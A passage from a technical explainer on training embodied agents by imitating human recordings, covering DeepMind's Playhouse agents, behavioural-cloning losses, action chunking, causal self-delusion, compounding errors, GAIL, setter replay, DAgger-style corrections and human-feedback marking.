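However, people who are paid to finish a conversation will finish it even if it bores them. Facebook compared a small agent with one about seven times larger. Crowdworkers found that the larger agent contradicted itself less and confused its character or location less often, but they marked 5.3% of its lines as repetitive or boring, compared with 2.1% for the small one. They reported having almost the same amount of fun with both. But players were 3.2 percentage points less likely to continue after talking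 to a larger agent. The crowdworker test covered only about 90 conversations per agent, and the researchers only suggest that players left out of boredom. Still, the difference is a good reason not to rely on paid raters alone to judge whether people would choose to talk to an agent.

Shuster and colleagues tried deleting careless players' data, using the stars to identify weak conversations, but accuracy fell slightly, from 87.1% to 86.7%. A stricter filter lowered it to 85.4%. This result may not hold for embodied agents, because an agent that copies actions could learn disruptive ones, such as building staircases out of cheesecake. In *Improviso*, Orkin instead asked players whether they would play with the same partner again, and kept them away from anyone they had disliked. He hoped that troublemakers would end up playing with each other, but too few people joined for him to find out.

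## Learning a first set of behaviours by copying people

Orkin's AI waitress searched its recordings whenever it had to act. DeepMind's agents use recordings only during training, after which the network acts without them.

### How training scores a copy

Behavioural cloning needs a measure of how badly the network predicts people, called the loss. For one recording it is

*L* = −Σₜ ln π(*a*ₜ | *o*≤*t*)

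Here *a*ₜ is the action the human solver took at moment *t*, and *o*≤*t* is everything the solver had seen and read by then. The loss is zero if the network gives every human action a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as any of those probabilities approaches zero. Training averages the loss over a batch of recordings and changes the network to reduce that average.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* derives this formula from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The agent should produce whole episodes with the same probabilities as people do. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of each of the player's choices and each of the world's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the terms for the world's responses can be dropped because training cannot change them.

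Suppose, for illustration, that a recording has 100 moments. The solver does nothing in 99 of them and grabs a toy robot in the other. The table compares an untrained network with two ways of improving it:

| Network | Probability of doing nothing, at each of the 99 moments | Probability of grabbing, at the right moment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.90 | 0.05 | 13.4 |
| Learns when to grab | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10.5 |
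| Predicts inactivity slightly better | 0.95 | 0.05 | 8.1 |

The last network has the lowest loss, although it will almost certainly fail to pick up the robot.

### Why most recorded moments contain no action

This example exaggerates the proportions, but the problem is real. The simulator runs at 30 steps a second, and people don't make decisions that often. Even when they aren't waiting for instructions, solvers use only some of the controls at once. Someone walking across a room holds down a key but may leave the mouse still, and grabs something only on arrival. As *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* points out, a grasp may happen once in an interaction, yet the loss gives it no more weight than each moment of inactivity around it.

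DeepMind's 2021 agent, the Multimodal Interactive Agent (MIA), separately predicts whether the person acts and which action they take, but every moment still has equal weight in training. Developers can also delete inactivity from the recordings, as DeepMind partly did with the Playroom data and OpenAI did more thoroughly for VPT. However, an agent sometimes needs to wait, and deleting inactivity removes examples of waiting.

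In *Game-TARS*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead weighted the actions differently in training. More than 90% of the actions in their recordings of people playing video games repeated the previous action. They gave each new action full weight and halved the weight with each repetition. With equal weights, their network predicted 59% of all actions correctly but only 12% of those that differed from the action before, so it had mostly learned to repeat itself. The new weights lowered accuracy on all actions to 47% but raised accuracy on changed actions to 39%. Success in combat tasks rose from 14.5% to 22.2%, but in another group of tasks it rose only from 45% to 46%.

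### From an image and a sentence to a movement

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* describes how MIA's network processes a setter's request, such as to take the white robot and place it on the bed.

An image-processing network turns the picture on the screen into a grid of 24 by 18 patches, each represented by 512 numbers. A second component splits the sentence into word fragments from a vocabulary of 4,000, so unusual words no longer have to be replaced with a placeholder, as they were in 2020. The patches and fragments then enter a shared transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The transformer can combine each word with information from any part of the image, such as "white robot" with the patches that show something white and robot-shaped.

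The transformer's output goes to a memory network, which carries a summary from one moment to the next. The agent needs this summary because the bed disappears from view when it turns towards the robot. Two parts of the network, called heads, read the memory. One produces movements, including turning, walking, grabbing and rotating objects. The other produces speech, up to 25 word pieces at a time, though it usually produces none.

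MIA's network has 57 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The 2020 agents practised identifying visible objects using the game engine's records, but MIA never receives information from the engine during training. On scripted tasks, MIA still outperformed, by 20% on average, the 2020 agent that relied on behavioural cloning and was trained on the same Playroom recordings.

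### Planning eight steps at a time

MIA receives a new image 3.75 times a second. After each image, it produces eight movement steps, covering about a quarter of a second, before receiving the next. A version that received an image before every step, 15 times a second, did clearly worse, even though it could correct itself sooner.

DeepMind did not know why and offered three guesses. Images further apart in time differ more, which may make it easier to learn why the person acted differently. Training can also start at any of the first eight images in a recording, which adds variety. Finally, the movement head may learn reusable sequences, such as reaching out and grabbing, that the rest of the network only has to trigger.

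Robotics researchers have since studied the same effect, which they call action chunking. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots on human demonstrations of 90 tasks. A person's action was easiest to predict from the image 10 steps earlier rather than the current one, which is consistent with people taking time to react. Robots that chose one action at a time from an old image did at least as well as robots that carried out whole sequences. In other settings, the delay did not fully explain the benefit of chunking. Learning to predict actions at many different delays also helped, because it made one network behave like a group of slightly different networks working together.

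Eight of MIA's steps last about as long as a typical human reaction to something on a screen, so reaction time may explain part of its improvement too. The comparison is loose because MIA has a memory and could in principle use older images anyway. However, Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, found that access to the past can hurt performance. They programmed simulated robot arms to move somewhat like people, which gave them unlimited demonstrations. Networks given a history of past situations predicted the demonstrations better but performed the tasks worse. One possible reason is that the network can infer the previous action from the history and simply repeat it. An agent that must commit to eight steps has fewer chances to do this.

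Lazzati and colleagues note that virtually all leading robot-control systems now use chunking in some form. *Lumine* (2025) describes an agent for large 3D game worlds that also groups its key presses into chunks.

### Tying words to things

Behavioural cloning teaches the meaning of words only indirectly. A solver looking for a robot and a solver looking for a teddy both turn around and walk forward, so for most of an episode the network can predict their actions without understanding the noun. The noun changes what the solver does only at a few moments, such as when the solver stops in front of one toy and not another.

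DeepMind therefore gave the network a second task during training, which was to decide whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode. To make the false pairs, the training program takes a batch of recordings and gives each image the instruction from the next recording. If *D* is the probability the network assigns to a pair being genuine, the loss for one image *v*, its own instruction *l* and a borrowed instruction *l*′ is

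−[ln *D*(*v*, *l*) + ln(1 − *D*(*v*, *l*′))]

The network can reduce this loss only by finding connections between what solvers see and what setters have asked for. A solver told to "Lift a red robot", for example, will probably soon have a red object in the middle of the screen. Training on many such examples favours representations of redness and robots that match the words "red" and "robot". Nobody has to label the objects in the images, because the recordings already show which words and images occurred together.

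The instruction also stays in the network's input until the setter gives another one, so every image after the first instruction can serve as a practice example, even though setters speak only a few times in an episode. The extra task slowed training by less than 1%.

This probably works better for the names of objects than for words describing positions or actions. Most borrowed instructions mention different objects, so the network can reject them by checking which objects are in view. It therefore gets little training in distinguishing "left of" from "right of", or lifting a robot from touching it.

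### What each part contributed

DeepMind retrained the agent several times, each time removing or changing one part of the design. It removed the images, the words, the matching task or the eight-step planning, or kept the images but reduced the grid from 432 patches to 30. Every change made the agent clearly worse.

Removing a part also changes the size of the network, which can itself affect performance, but size is unlikely to explain two of the results. The version without eight-step planning did worse than the full agent even though it had more parameters (66 million versus 57 million). The version with the coarser grid was the same size as the full agent, which suggests that it did worse because it lost visual detail.

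*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that a version of MIA without image input answered questions reasonably well, presumably because many questions have only a few likely answers, but failed almost every instruction. Success rates on questions can therefore be misleading, because a correct "yes" is much weaker evidence that an agent has understood a request than carrying out an instruction, such as putting a robot on the bed.

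### How well the copy worked

In live sessions with people, MIA succeeded in over 70% of interactions, according to the main text of the 2021 paper. This was 75% of the human success rate in the same role, which would put the human rate at about 93% if MIA's was 70%. The paper's abstract instead gives 75% as MIA's own success rate. The summary by Abramson and colleagues matches the main text, so "over 70%" is the better figure.

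The people giving instructions also judged whether MIA had succeeded. They made the kinds of request they would make to another person and did not look for weaknesses, so the result is little evidence of how MIA would cope with somebody trying to confuse it. On scripted tasks, MIA was best at going to objects and lifting them, and weaker at counting and at placing one object relative to another.

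This is a strong result for an agent that had only copied people and never received a reward. It sometimes did things the researchers had not planned for, such as tidying a room or asking what an ambiguous instruction meant.

Better prediction did not reliably produce a better agent. Developers usually stop training when a network's predictions on unseen recordings stop improving, because beyond that point it is starting to memorise its training examples. DeepMind's agents always did worse with people when training stopped at that point than when it continued. Park and Levine saw the same thing with their robot arms. They suggest, with only indirect evidence, that a network that has partly memorised its examples stays closer to what a demonstrator did, and so gets into unfamiliar situations less often.

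### Copying the average player

Behavioural cloning trains the network to reproduce whatever solvers did, including their pauses, detours and mistakes, and by itself gives an expert's recording no more weight than a clumsy one. In one set of test scenarios, the average person succeeded about 73% of the time, while experts came close to 100%. Some of the average person's failures were due to raters being too strict or making errors, but others occurred because players misread the instruction or were clumsy with the controls.

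In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an agent trained by copying people stopped getting better at placing one object next to another after about 700,000 training updates. Adding reinforcement learning based on human judgments roughly doubled its success rate on this task.

To do better than the people in the recordings, an agent needs some idea of what they were trying to achieve. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives the example of a program that copies a strong Go player. The program has no move to copy in a position the player never faced, but if it infers that the player wants to win, it can practise winning from that position and may discover moves the player never made.

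### Actions without the reasons for them

A copied action can also mislead the agent that performs it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that the prize is in box 1 whenever the expert opens box 1.

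Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. It picks box 1 with probability ½. It then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is still ½. In the recordings, opening box 1 always led to a prize because the person choosing knew where the prize was, and the model treats its own guess as the same kind of choice.

Let *h* be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* what happens next. A model that treats its own action as evidence calculates

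P(*h* | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(*h*) P(*a* | *h*) P(*o* | *h*, *a*)

whereas the correct calculation is

P(*h* | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ P(*h*) P(*o* | *h*, *a*)

The factor P(*a* | *h*) belongs in the calculation only if whoever chose the action knew *h*. Ortega and colleagues call the error of including it in other cases a self-delusion.

The error can persist despite repeated evidence against it. In the second example, an expert plays five slot machines and knows which is best. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. Suppose a model imitating this expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third. But the model also counts its own choice as the expert's, which multiplies those odds by six, so they double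 after a losing play. In one run, the model chose machine 3 on 19 of 20 plays, although machine 1 was the best. It settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs, while a model using the correct calculation found machine 1 in all three.

More recordings would not help, because none of them contains the missing fact. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related example. A human driver brakes on seeing the tail light of the car in front, and a program without data on the tail light is not guaranteed to match the driver, however closely it copies the braking.

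*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) predicts a large delusion when most of the evidence about the hidden fact comes from the expert's choices, and a small one when most of it comes from how the world responds. The Playhouse is fairly favourable here because the setter has typed the most important hidden fact about a solver, the goal, into the chat box. An agent that copies solitary players has to guess the goal from their behaviour, so it is more exposed to delusion.

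Even in the Playhouse, the agent cannot see everything a person can. Its image is only 96 pixels wide, and a person with a sharper view might spot the white robot on a distant shelf and walk straight towards it. An agent that copies this may learn that walking straight towards a shelf means the robot is there. If it later heads for a shelf by chance, it could carry on as though it had seen the robot. DeepMind did not measure how often this error occurred. The 2021 paper cites Ortega and colleagues and leaves open whether current methods can recover the intentions behind human behaviour.

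*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that copying first is still efficient, because learning how a task works takes a great deal of data, which recordings can provide. The model can then lose the delusion with little further training on its own interactions. The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose also requires the agent to act. An expert who knows the hidden fact watches the agent and shows, at each step, what they would have done. Recordings of two people playing together cannot supply those corrections, because the agent took no part in them.

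## The gap between human-human recordings and live human-agent interaction

A recording of two people shows what a competent solver did in the situations that competent solvers get into. An agent trained to imitate such recordings will encounter other situations when it acts on its own. Researchers call this kind of difference between training data and actual use a distribution shift.

When an agent takes the solver's place, its own mistakes lead it into situations that no human solver reached, such as standing in a corner holding the wrong toy. The setter may also speak and behave differently toward an agent than toward a person, and may ask for different things, especially after learning what the agent can do.

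### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent's action differs from an expert's with probability ε in the situations that the expert reaches. Over a task of *T* actions, one might expect about ε*T* mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why the damage can be much greater. If each action costs between 0 and 1, and *J* is the total cost of the task, then

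*J*(agent) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε

and on some tasks the loss really does grow with the square of *T*.

The square comes from mistakes that the agent cannot undo. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) considers an agent that never recovers from its first error. That error comes at action *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1), and the agent loses that action and all later ones, *T* − *t* + 1 in total. Summing over *t* gives an expected loss of about ε*T*²/2 when errors are rare. Doubling the task's length roughly doubles both the chance of an error and the average number of actions lost to it, so the expected loss roughly quadruples.

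The Playroom agents took 15 actions a second. The table assumes, for illustration, a 0.1% chance of error per action:

| | 28-second task | Five-minute session |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 420 | 4,500 |
| Chance of finishing without an error | 66% | 1% |
| Average share of actions lost if the agent never recovers | 18% | 78% |
| Average share lost if each error costs one second | 1.5% | 1.5% |

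The last two rows show how much depends on recovery, and real agents often do recover. MIA, DeepMind's 2021 agent, succeeded in over 70% of its interactions with people, and a request in the Playhouse took an average of 39 seconds, or about 585 actions. Even if every failure came from a single unrecoverable error, MIA made such an error only about once in 1,600 actions. Networks of this kind mispredict people's actions far more often. The one that Wang, Li and colleagues trained on video games got about 41% of actions wrong before they changed its training. Most of MIA's departures from human behaviour must therefore have been harmless or reversible.

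When the agent makes a mistake in the virtual house, it often ends up in a situation that the human-human recordings cover. If it drops a toy, for example, the toy lands on the floor, and the recordings include many examples of people picking toys up off the floor.

### When more recordings do not help

Ross and colleagues tested copying in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The track floats in space, so a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. They trained a program to copy a person's steering, but its kart kept falling off. Training on more laps did not help, because the laps were all very similar and included few examples of how to get back from the edge.

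The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program with access to the game's internal data, always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The program trained to imitate it often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert had never been in that position and so had never shown how to get out of it.

Ross and colleagues also give a condition under which the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Suppose an expert who took over after any wrong action would lose at most *u* compared with never having made the mistake. The agent's extra loss is then at most *u*ε*T*, but here ε must be the agent's error rate in the situations that the *agent* reaches. The world must allow recovery, and the agent must know how to recover. Recordings of people can teach the agent to recover only to the extent that people made similar mistakes and repaired them.

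Some theorists think the squared growth makes copying look worse than it is. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed training with the logarithmic loss, the one DeepMind used. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and the agent uses one policy throughout the task, the agent's shortfall in reward relative to the expert grows only linearly with the task's length. If the total reward has a fixed limit, as when only final success counts, the shortfall need not grow with length at all. In these cases, without further assumptions, having an expert correct the agent during its own play offers no general advantage over recordings. In their experiments, agents trained to copy a simulated walker and an Atari player did no worse on longer tasks, as the theory predicts.

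DeepMind's recordings don't meet these conditions very well. The main results assume that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly, but human solvers see a sharper picture than the agent does and vary in how they act. Foster and colleagues show that when experts vary, squared growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable. They also accept that interactive correction probably has benefits in practice that existing theory is too coarse to explain.

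Errors can compound much faster in physical control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with task length when actions vary continuously, as a robot's motor force does. In its experiments, carrying out actions in short sequences reduced the problem, which may be another reason MIA did better when it planned eight steps at a time. The paper also proves that copying avoids compounding errors if the expert's data cover a wide enough range of situations. Hundreds of contractors with different habits and skill levels probably cover a wider range than a single good driver, so some of the clumsiness in DeepMind's recordings may have been useful.

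### Rewarding situations that look human

In 2020, DeepMind tried to teach its agents to get back on course by letting them practise. It used generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which trains a second network alongside the agent. This network, the discriminator, looks at a short clip and estimates the probability *D* that the clip came from a human solver and not from the agent. The agent's reward at that moment is

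*r* = −ln(1 − *D*)

The reward is about 0.1 if *D* is 0.1, 0.7 if *D* is 0.5, and 2.3 if *D* is 0.9. The discriminator keeps training on the agent's latest behaviour, so the agent has to keep improving to get the same reward.

In DeepMind's GAIL setup, the discriminator received the same images and words as the solver, but not the solver's actions. Copying already taught the agent which action to take in familiar situations, so GAIL was used to bring it back to them. An agent that wanders toward a bare wall can get more reward by turning back to the toys, even if no recording shows a person recovering from that spot.

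A discriminator can also tell the clips apart by details unrelated to the task. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives the example of a network memorising that a patch of the image had a particular shade of pink in one human recording. To discourage this, DeepMind randomly cropped, rotated and distorted the images, and trained the discriminator on the same image-instruction matching task as the agent. The resulting reward reflected the setter's instruction to some extent. When an agent put a white robot on the bed as asked, its reward rose as it found the robot and again as it put the robot down. When the researchers changed the colour in the instruction to one that matched no robot in the room, the same actions received little reward.

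In the experiment on putting a named object on the bed, an agent rewarded by GAIL learned nothing unless it also copied people. This is probably because everything an untrained agent does looks about equally unlike a person, so *D* stays near zero and the reward hardly varies. An agent that only copied people seemed to carry random objects to the bed. Adding GAIL helped it choose the right object. Adding practice at matching images with instructions and naming the objects in view helped at least as much, and the agent trained with all of these methods did best.

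### Replaying the setter

An agent practising as a solver needs someone to give it instructions. DeepMind had another copy of the agent play the setter, but early in training its instructions often made no sense. Half of the practice episodes therefore used setter replay, which re-created the room from a human recording and replayed the setter's movements and words step by step while the agent acted freely as the solver.

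The agent gets sensible requests this way, but from a partner that cannot react to it. If the agent asks "Which robot?", it gets an answer only if the original solver happened to ask the same thing at the same moment. The replayed setter won't take an object that the agent holds out, and it may walk into something the agent needs. For this reason, DeepMind left requests to hand something over or to do two things in a row out of its tests with replayed setters. The method also depends on restoring every object to its original place, which a game engine does instantly but a robotics laboratory can't.

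Setter replay became more important in 2022, when DeepMind used it for most of its reinforcement learning from human judgments. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the agent earned similar rewards on recordings it had practised with and on recordings kept out of training, so it was not just memorising particular episodes. But the researchers acknowledge that replay does not easily teach back-and-forth conversation and limits practice to requests somebody has already recorded.

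DeepMind measured what each part of the 2020 method contributed by having raters watch agents respond to replayed setters:

| Training | Episodes in which the solver succeeded |
|---|---|
| Copying alone | 20% |
| Copying, plus practice at linking images and words | 37% |
| The same, plus GAIL | 47% |
| The same, plus setter replay | 57% |
| Human solvers, for comparison | over 90% |

The researchers trained each version only twice and lacked the resources to tune each one thoroughly, so the exact differences between versions are uncertain. The ranking of the versions is more reliable, because scripted tests and live sessions with people produced much the same order.

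Training agents to link images and words added 17 points without any practice in the world. It may still have helped them in unfamiliar situations, since an agent that recognises a white robot from any angle is less likely to be confused by an odd view of it. GAIL and setter replay together added another 20 points. The agents that had practised with GAIL were worse than the others at predicting what people did in unseen recordings but carried out more requests, as one would expect if they had learned to deal with situations that the recordings don't contain.

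A year later, DeepMind stopped using GAIL. MIA, which had a better network and more recordings, did well without any practice in the environment, at least on requests that took less than a minute. Its success rate can't be compared directly with the 57%, because it was measured in a different environment with a different test.

### How people behave toward an agent

Setter replay can also be used to estimate how much the results depend on the human partner, since a replayed setter was talking to a person, while a live setter is talking to the agent. DeepMind had people instruct four of its 2020 agents in real time, and raters judged 27,895 of these episodes. The best agent succeeded in 59% of its live episodes, compared with 57% with replayed setters. The other agents' live and replay scores were also close. The researchers suggest that live setters may have helped slightly by reacting to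 the agent, for example by keeping out of its way.

The change of partner therefore made little difference in these games. This is less surprising given that the setters were contractors following the same prompts as before, wanted the game to go well, and typed their request before the agent had done much for them to react to. People have more time to adjust to an agent over a longer relationship.

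Research on chatbots gives a better idea of what people change when they talk to a machine. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared messages customers sent to human support staff with messages sent to a chatbot. They had a language model score each message from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Messages to people scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much information they gave or how clearly they stated the request.

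Other studies find that people engage in less social talk with an AI than with each other. In *Out of sync* (2026), student teams worked with an AI teammate for five weeks. Their replies to it contained less agreement, less social language and fewer exclamations than their replies to each other. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) asked computer science students how they had behaved with a human tutor and an AI tutor. Fourteen noticed no difference in their behavior, while nine recalled more social conversation with the human. Seven expected the human to understand them better, so they spelled things out more for the AI.

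These changes could partly cancel out for an agent in the Playhouse, because bad grammar makes requests harder to understand while more explicit wording makes them easier. The loss of "please" and "thank you" should hardly affect an agent whose job is to fetch things.

People also adjust their behaviour to avoid repeating themselves. *Everything Counts* (2025) analyses a conversation between two people and a robot that cuts in with "what" before one of them has finished saying goodbye. He changes how he speaks and stands to suit what the robot's sensors can pick up, while his companion stays silent so as not to interfere. The two lower their voices when they talk to each other so that the robot won't respond. A recording of two people alone would contain none of these adjustments.

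There is less evidence on patience. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 12 of 22 participants changed how they behaved in response to the chatbot, and one gave up on frustrating conversations after 10 messages. In the game CerealBar, a person directs an agent and can press a button to abandon a bad attempt. People pressed it for 15.2% of instructions at first and 8.7% after the agent had improved. Fewer failures probably explain most of that drop. Neither figure measures whether people are more or less patient with an agent than with another person, which anyone planning to use human-human recordings would need to know.

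Some studies find that people treat machines much like other people. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examined conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages and found that people adopted the chatbot's way of writing at about the rate they adopt one another's. *Mind the Style* (2026) found that a chatbot's communication style had little effect on how people wrote during a short navigation task, although some features of their language did converge. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people teaching a robot tended to use the robot's words, particularly when no other person was present. If people do this with a Playhouse agent, they will drift toward words in its vocabulary, which will make its task easier.

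Zhang and Yu trained a language model on 13,000 messages to human staff, then tested whether it could identify what customers wanted from a chatbot. Adding rewritten copies of the training messages, some blunter and some more formal, improved its accuracy by 2.9% in relative terms. Training only on the blunt copies, which most resembled real messages to chatbots, made it 2.6% worse. Variety in the training data helped more than imitating the expected style. The modest gain suggests that the change in style was not a serious obstacle, but measuring the harm it did would require also testing the model on messages to human staff.

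### How the requests change

CerealBar provides the best measurements of what people ask an embodied agent to do over time. In this game, a leader and a follower move around a 3D landscape and collect sets of matching cards. The leader types instructions, and the follower carries them out. *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) trained a follower agent on 8,790 instructions from games between people, then had crowdworkers lead it through 11 rounds, retraining it after each round on the leaders' approval and disapproval. The share of instructions it carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%.

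The leaders were also learning. To separate their learning from the agent's, Suhr and Artzi brought back the original agent at the end and randomly assigned leaders to it or the latest agent, without telling them which. The original agent now scored 70.4%, although it had not changed, and the latest one scored 83.6%. People's adaptation therefore accounted for roughly 20% of the total improvement.

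The length of instructions stayed steady at about 8.6 words, but their content changed:

| Share of instructions that | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| ask for a single card | 81.5% | 88.7% |
| ask for several cards | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| ask for no card | 12.0% | 7.7% |
| mention an object such as a tree or a pond | 17.9% | 13.5% |

Suhr and Artzi suggest that leaders avoided asking for several cards because one error could spoil the rest of the attempt. Leaders also left more of the walking to the agent. Their own steps per set of cards fell from 10.0 to 8.9, while the agent's rose from 14.8 to 15.3.

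An agent can appear to improve because people have stopped asking it for difficult things. If developers then retrain it on those easier requests, it gets fewer and fewer examples of the skills it lacks. Assigning prompts, as DeepMind did, keeps the mix of requests steady but prevents developers from learning what people would choose to ask for.

When DeepMind built a test for its 2022 agents, it told people to make requests they thought the agent would struggle with, and drew 162 test scenarios from those sessions. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* warns that people may change what they ask for between one live evaluation and the next, so two agents tested months apart may not have faced equally difficult requests.

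### A judge that had only seen people

The shift affects networks that judge behaviour as well as those that produce it. In 2020, DeepMind trained a network to decide whether a solver had carried out an instruction. It learned from episodes in which human solvers succeeded 93% of the time, so always answering "success" would have made it 93% accurate on those episodes.

The researchers avoided this problem by using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that the judge labels correctly. A judge that always outputs "success" therefore scores 50%. The judge scored 82% on human episodes it had not seen and 62% on episodes of the best agent. Additional human raters scored about 90% on a mixture of human and agent episodes.

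The judge seems to have done worse on agents because they fail in ways that people don't. A person usually fails by misreading an instruction or confusing two objects, whereas an agent may hover beside the right object without picking it up. The agent's episodes don't seem to have been more ambiguous, since raters agreed with one another about as often on agents as on people. If anything, the 62% figure overstates how well the method works, because the researchers chose among versions of the judge partly by how well they did on two earlier agents, even though it trained only on people.

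Its predictions were much more accurate when averaged over many episodes than for single episodes. Across many versions of the agent, the success rates it predicted closely matched those from human raters (*R*² = 0.923, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected episodes can cancel out in an average. Such a judge can help a developer choose between agents, but it's a poor source of reward, because reinforcement learning depends on identifying which attempts went well.

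Judgments of an agent also go out of date as the agent changes. The 2022 paper points out that raters can mark only the behaviour they see. The reward model is therefore reliable only for agents that behave somewhat like the one people judged, so developers have to keep collecting new judgments.

### Correcting the agent where it goes wrong

The most direct remedy for the agent's own errors is to show it what to do in the situations it actually reaches. Ross and colleagues do this with a procedure called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer first trains an agent on an expert's recordings. The agent then acts, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches. The developer adds these examples to the original recordings, retrains the agent on the combined data, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the data cover the situations that the agent's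 own behavior produces, so its error rate is low in those situations, as the *u*ε*T* guarantee requires.

In the kart game, with one lap of new data per round, the program almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., it travelled about 3,000 units per stage out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. It did slightly better there when the expert sometimes took the controls in early rounds, which freed Mario when he was stuck and exposed the program to more of the stage.

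A person watching an agent act 15 times a second cannot easily specify the right action for thousands of situations, as a planning program can. Many robotics projects therefore let a person take control when the robot makes a mistake and record the correction. DeepMind recorded similar takeovers in the Playhouse.

Recent experiments support the principle. The robot in *Pixel-UMI* (2026) learned to fold a box and hang up a jacket. After training on human demonstrations, its average progress through the two tasks was only 7%. One round of corrections raised this to 51%, and a second to 80%. Each round let the robot get further, so the next corrections dealt with mistakes later in the task. Training only on the moments when a person intervened reached 70%, less than training on whole corrected attempts. In *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), neither of two robot policies trained only on successful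 demonstrations ever folded a garment, and human corrections improved both substantially.

More data of any kind might have helped these robots, so comparisons with equal amounts of ordinary data are more informative. *DreamVLA* (2026) made one with a simulated humanoid on four tasks. On one task, three rounds of DAgger raised success from 0% to 54%, while the same number of ordinary expert demonstrations left it at 0%. On another, where the robot already succeeded 51% of the time, DAgger raised success to 60% and ordinary demonstrations raised it to 54%. Corrections seem to matter most when an early mistake makes the rest of the task impossible. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) also found that corrections helped more than the same number of extra demonstrations on all four robot-hand tasks where a person could take over.

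A few corrections can greatly improve a robot's performance, but the gain varies by task. In *FlowDAgger* (2026), 10 corrections raised a robot's success rate at packing a toolbox from 13% to 80%, though 20 raised its success rate at inserting a plug only from 60% to 72%. Robots may also need less supervision as they improve. *RoboPrompt* (2026) reports that the amount of steering they needed fell or stayed about the same as their success rates rose over successive rounds.

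These comparisons count episodes, not hours of human attention. A supervisor has to watch the robot even when it makes no mistakes, whereas a demonstrator produces useful data the whole time. The robots also practised a few fixed tasks, in which the same few mistakes probably recur. People made about 1.2 million requests in the Playhouse recordings, and an agent can fail at each in many ways, so a few dozen corrections would cover very little of what can go wrong.

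For an agent that takes instructions, live correction repairs mistakes and also records what people ask of agents and how they phrase it, because the setter in these sessions is talking to an agent and choosing the requests.

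## Learning from people who instruct, judge and correct the agent

MIA, DeepMind's 2021 agent, could carry out most requests in the Playhouse but could not learn from its failures. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how DeepMind added a way to do this. Raters marked where an agent of the same design, trained by imitation, made progress and where it went wrong, and DeepMind used those marks for the new training.

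### Instructing the agent and taking over from it

In these sessions, a person always played the setter and the agent the solver. The setters worked from prompts much like the earlier ones.

Some sessions had a third participant, the co-pilot, who watched the agent's view of the house. When the agent clearly failed, the co-pilot took control of its avatar, finished the task and handed control back, a process called a takeover.

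The agent keeps track of its own previous actions, but when a co-pilot takes over, the avatar moves in ways the agent did not choose. When the agent regains control, its memory could then be wrong about the current situation, for example by representing the avatar's hand as empty when it is holding a duck. To prevent this, the software fed the co-pilot's actions into the agent's network as though the agent had taken them.

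In a takeover, a person demonstrates the right behaviour exactly where the agent is weak, which is the kind of data DAgger collects. DeepMind used this data less directly. The new agent still learned by imitation from recordings of two people, so the co-pilots' corrections influenced it mainly through the marks that raters gave them. The developers also used takeovers to identify requests the agent had failed, and looked among these for scenarios to use in later tests.

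### Marking progress and mistakes

The raters watched recordings, moving a cursor to go backwards or forwards and reading the dialogue beside the video. They could click to mark any moment as positive or negative. DeepMind told them to mark a moment as positive when the solver completed an instruction or made progress towards completing one, and as negative when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant.

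The guidelines use the example "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom". The solver gets a positive mark each for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf, and a negative mark for picking up something else, wandering into a different room or knocking over other objects. Raters also marked whether each thing the solver wrote was relevant and correct.

Raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, an average of about 14 marks per five-minute episode, or one every 21 seconds. Some episodes came from sessions between two people, which typically contain long stretches of good behaviour, and some contained takeovers, in which a mistake is followed by its repair. Most episodes had only one rater, so there was usually no second rater to catch an error.

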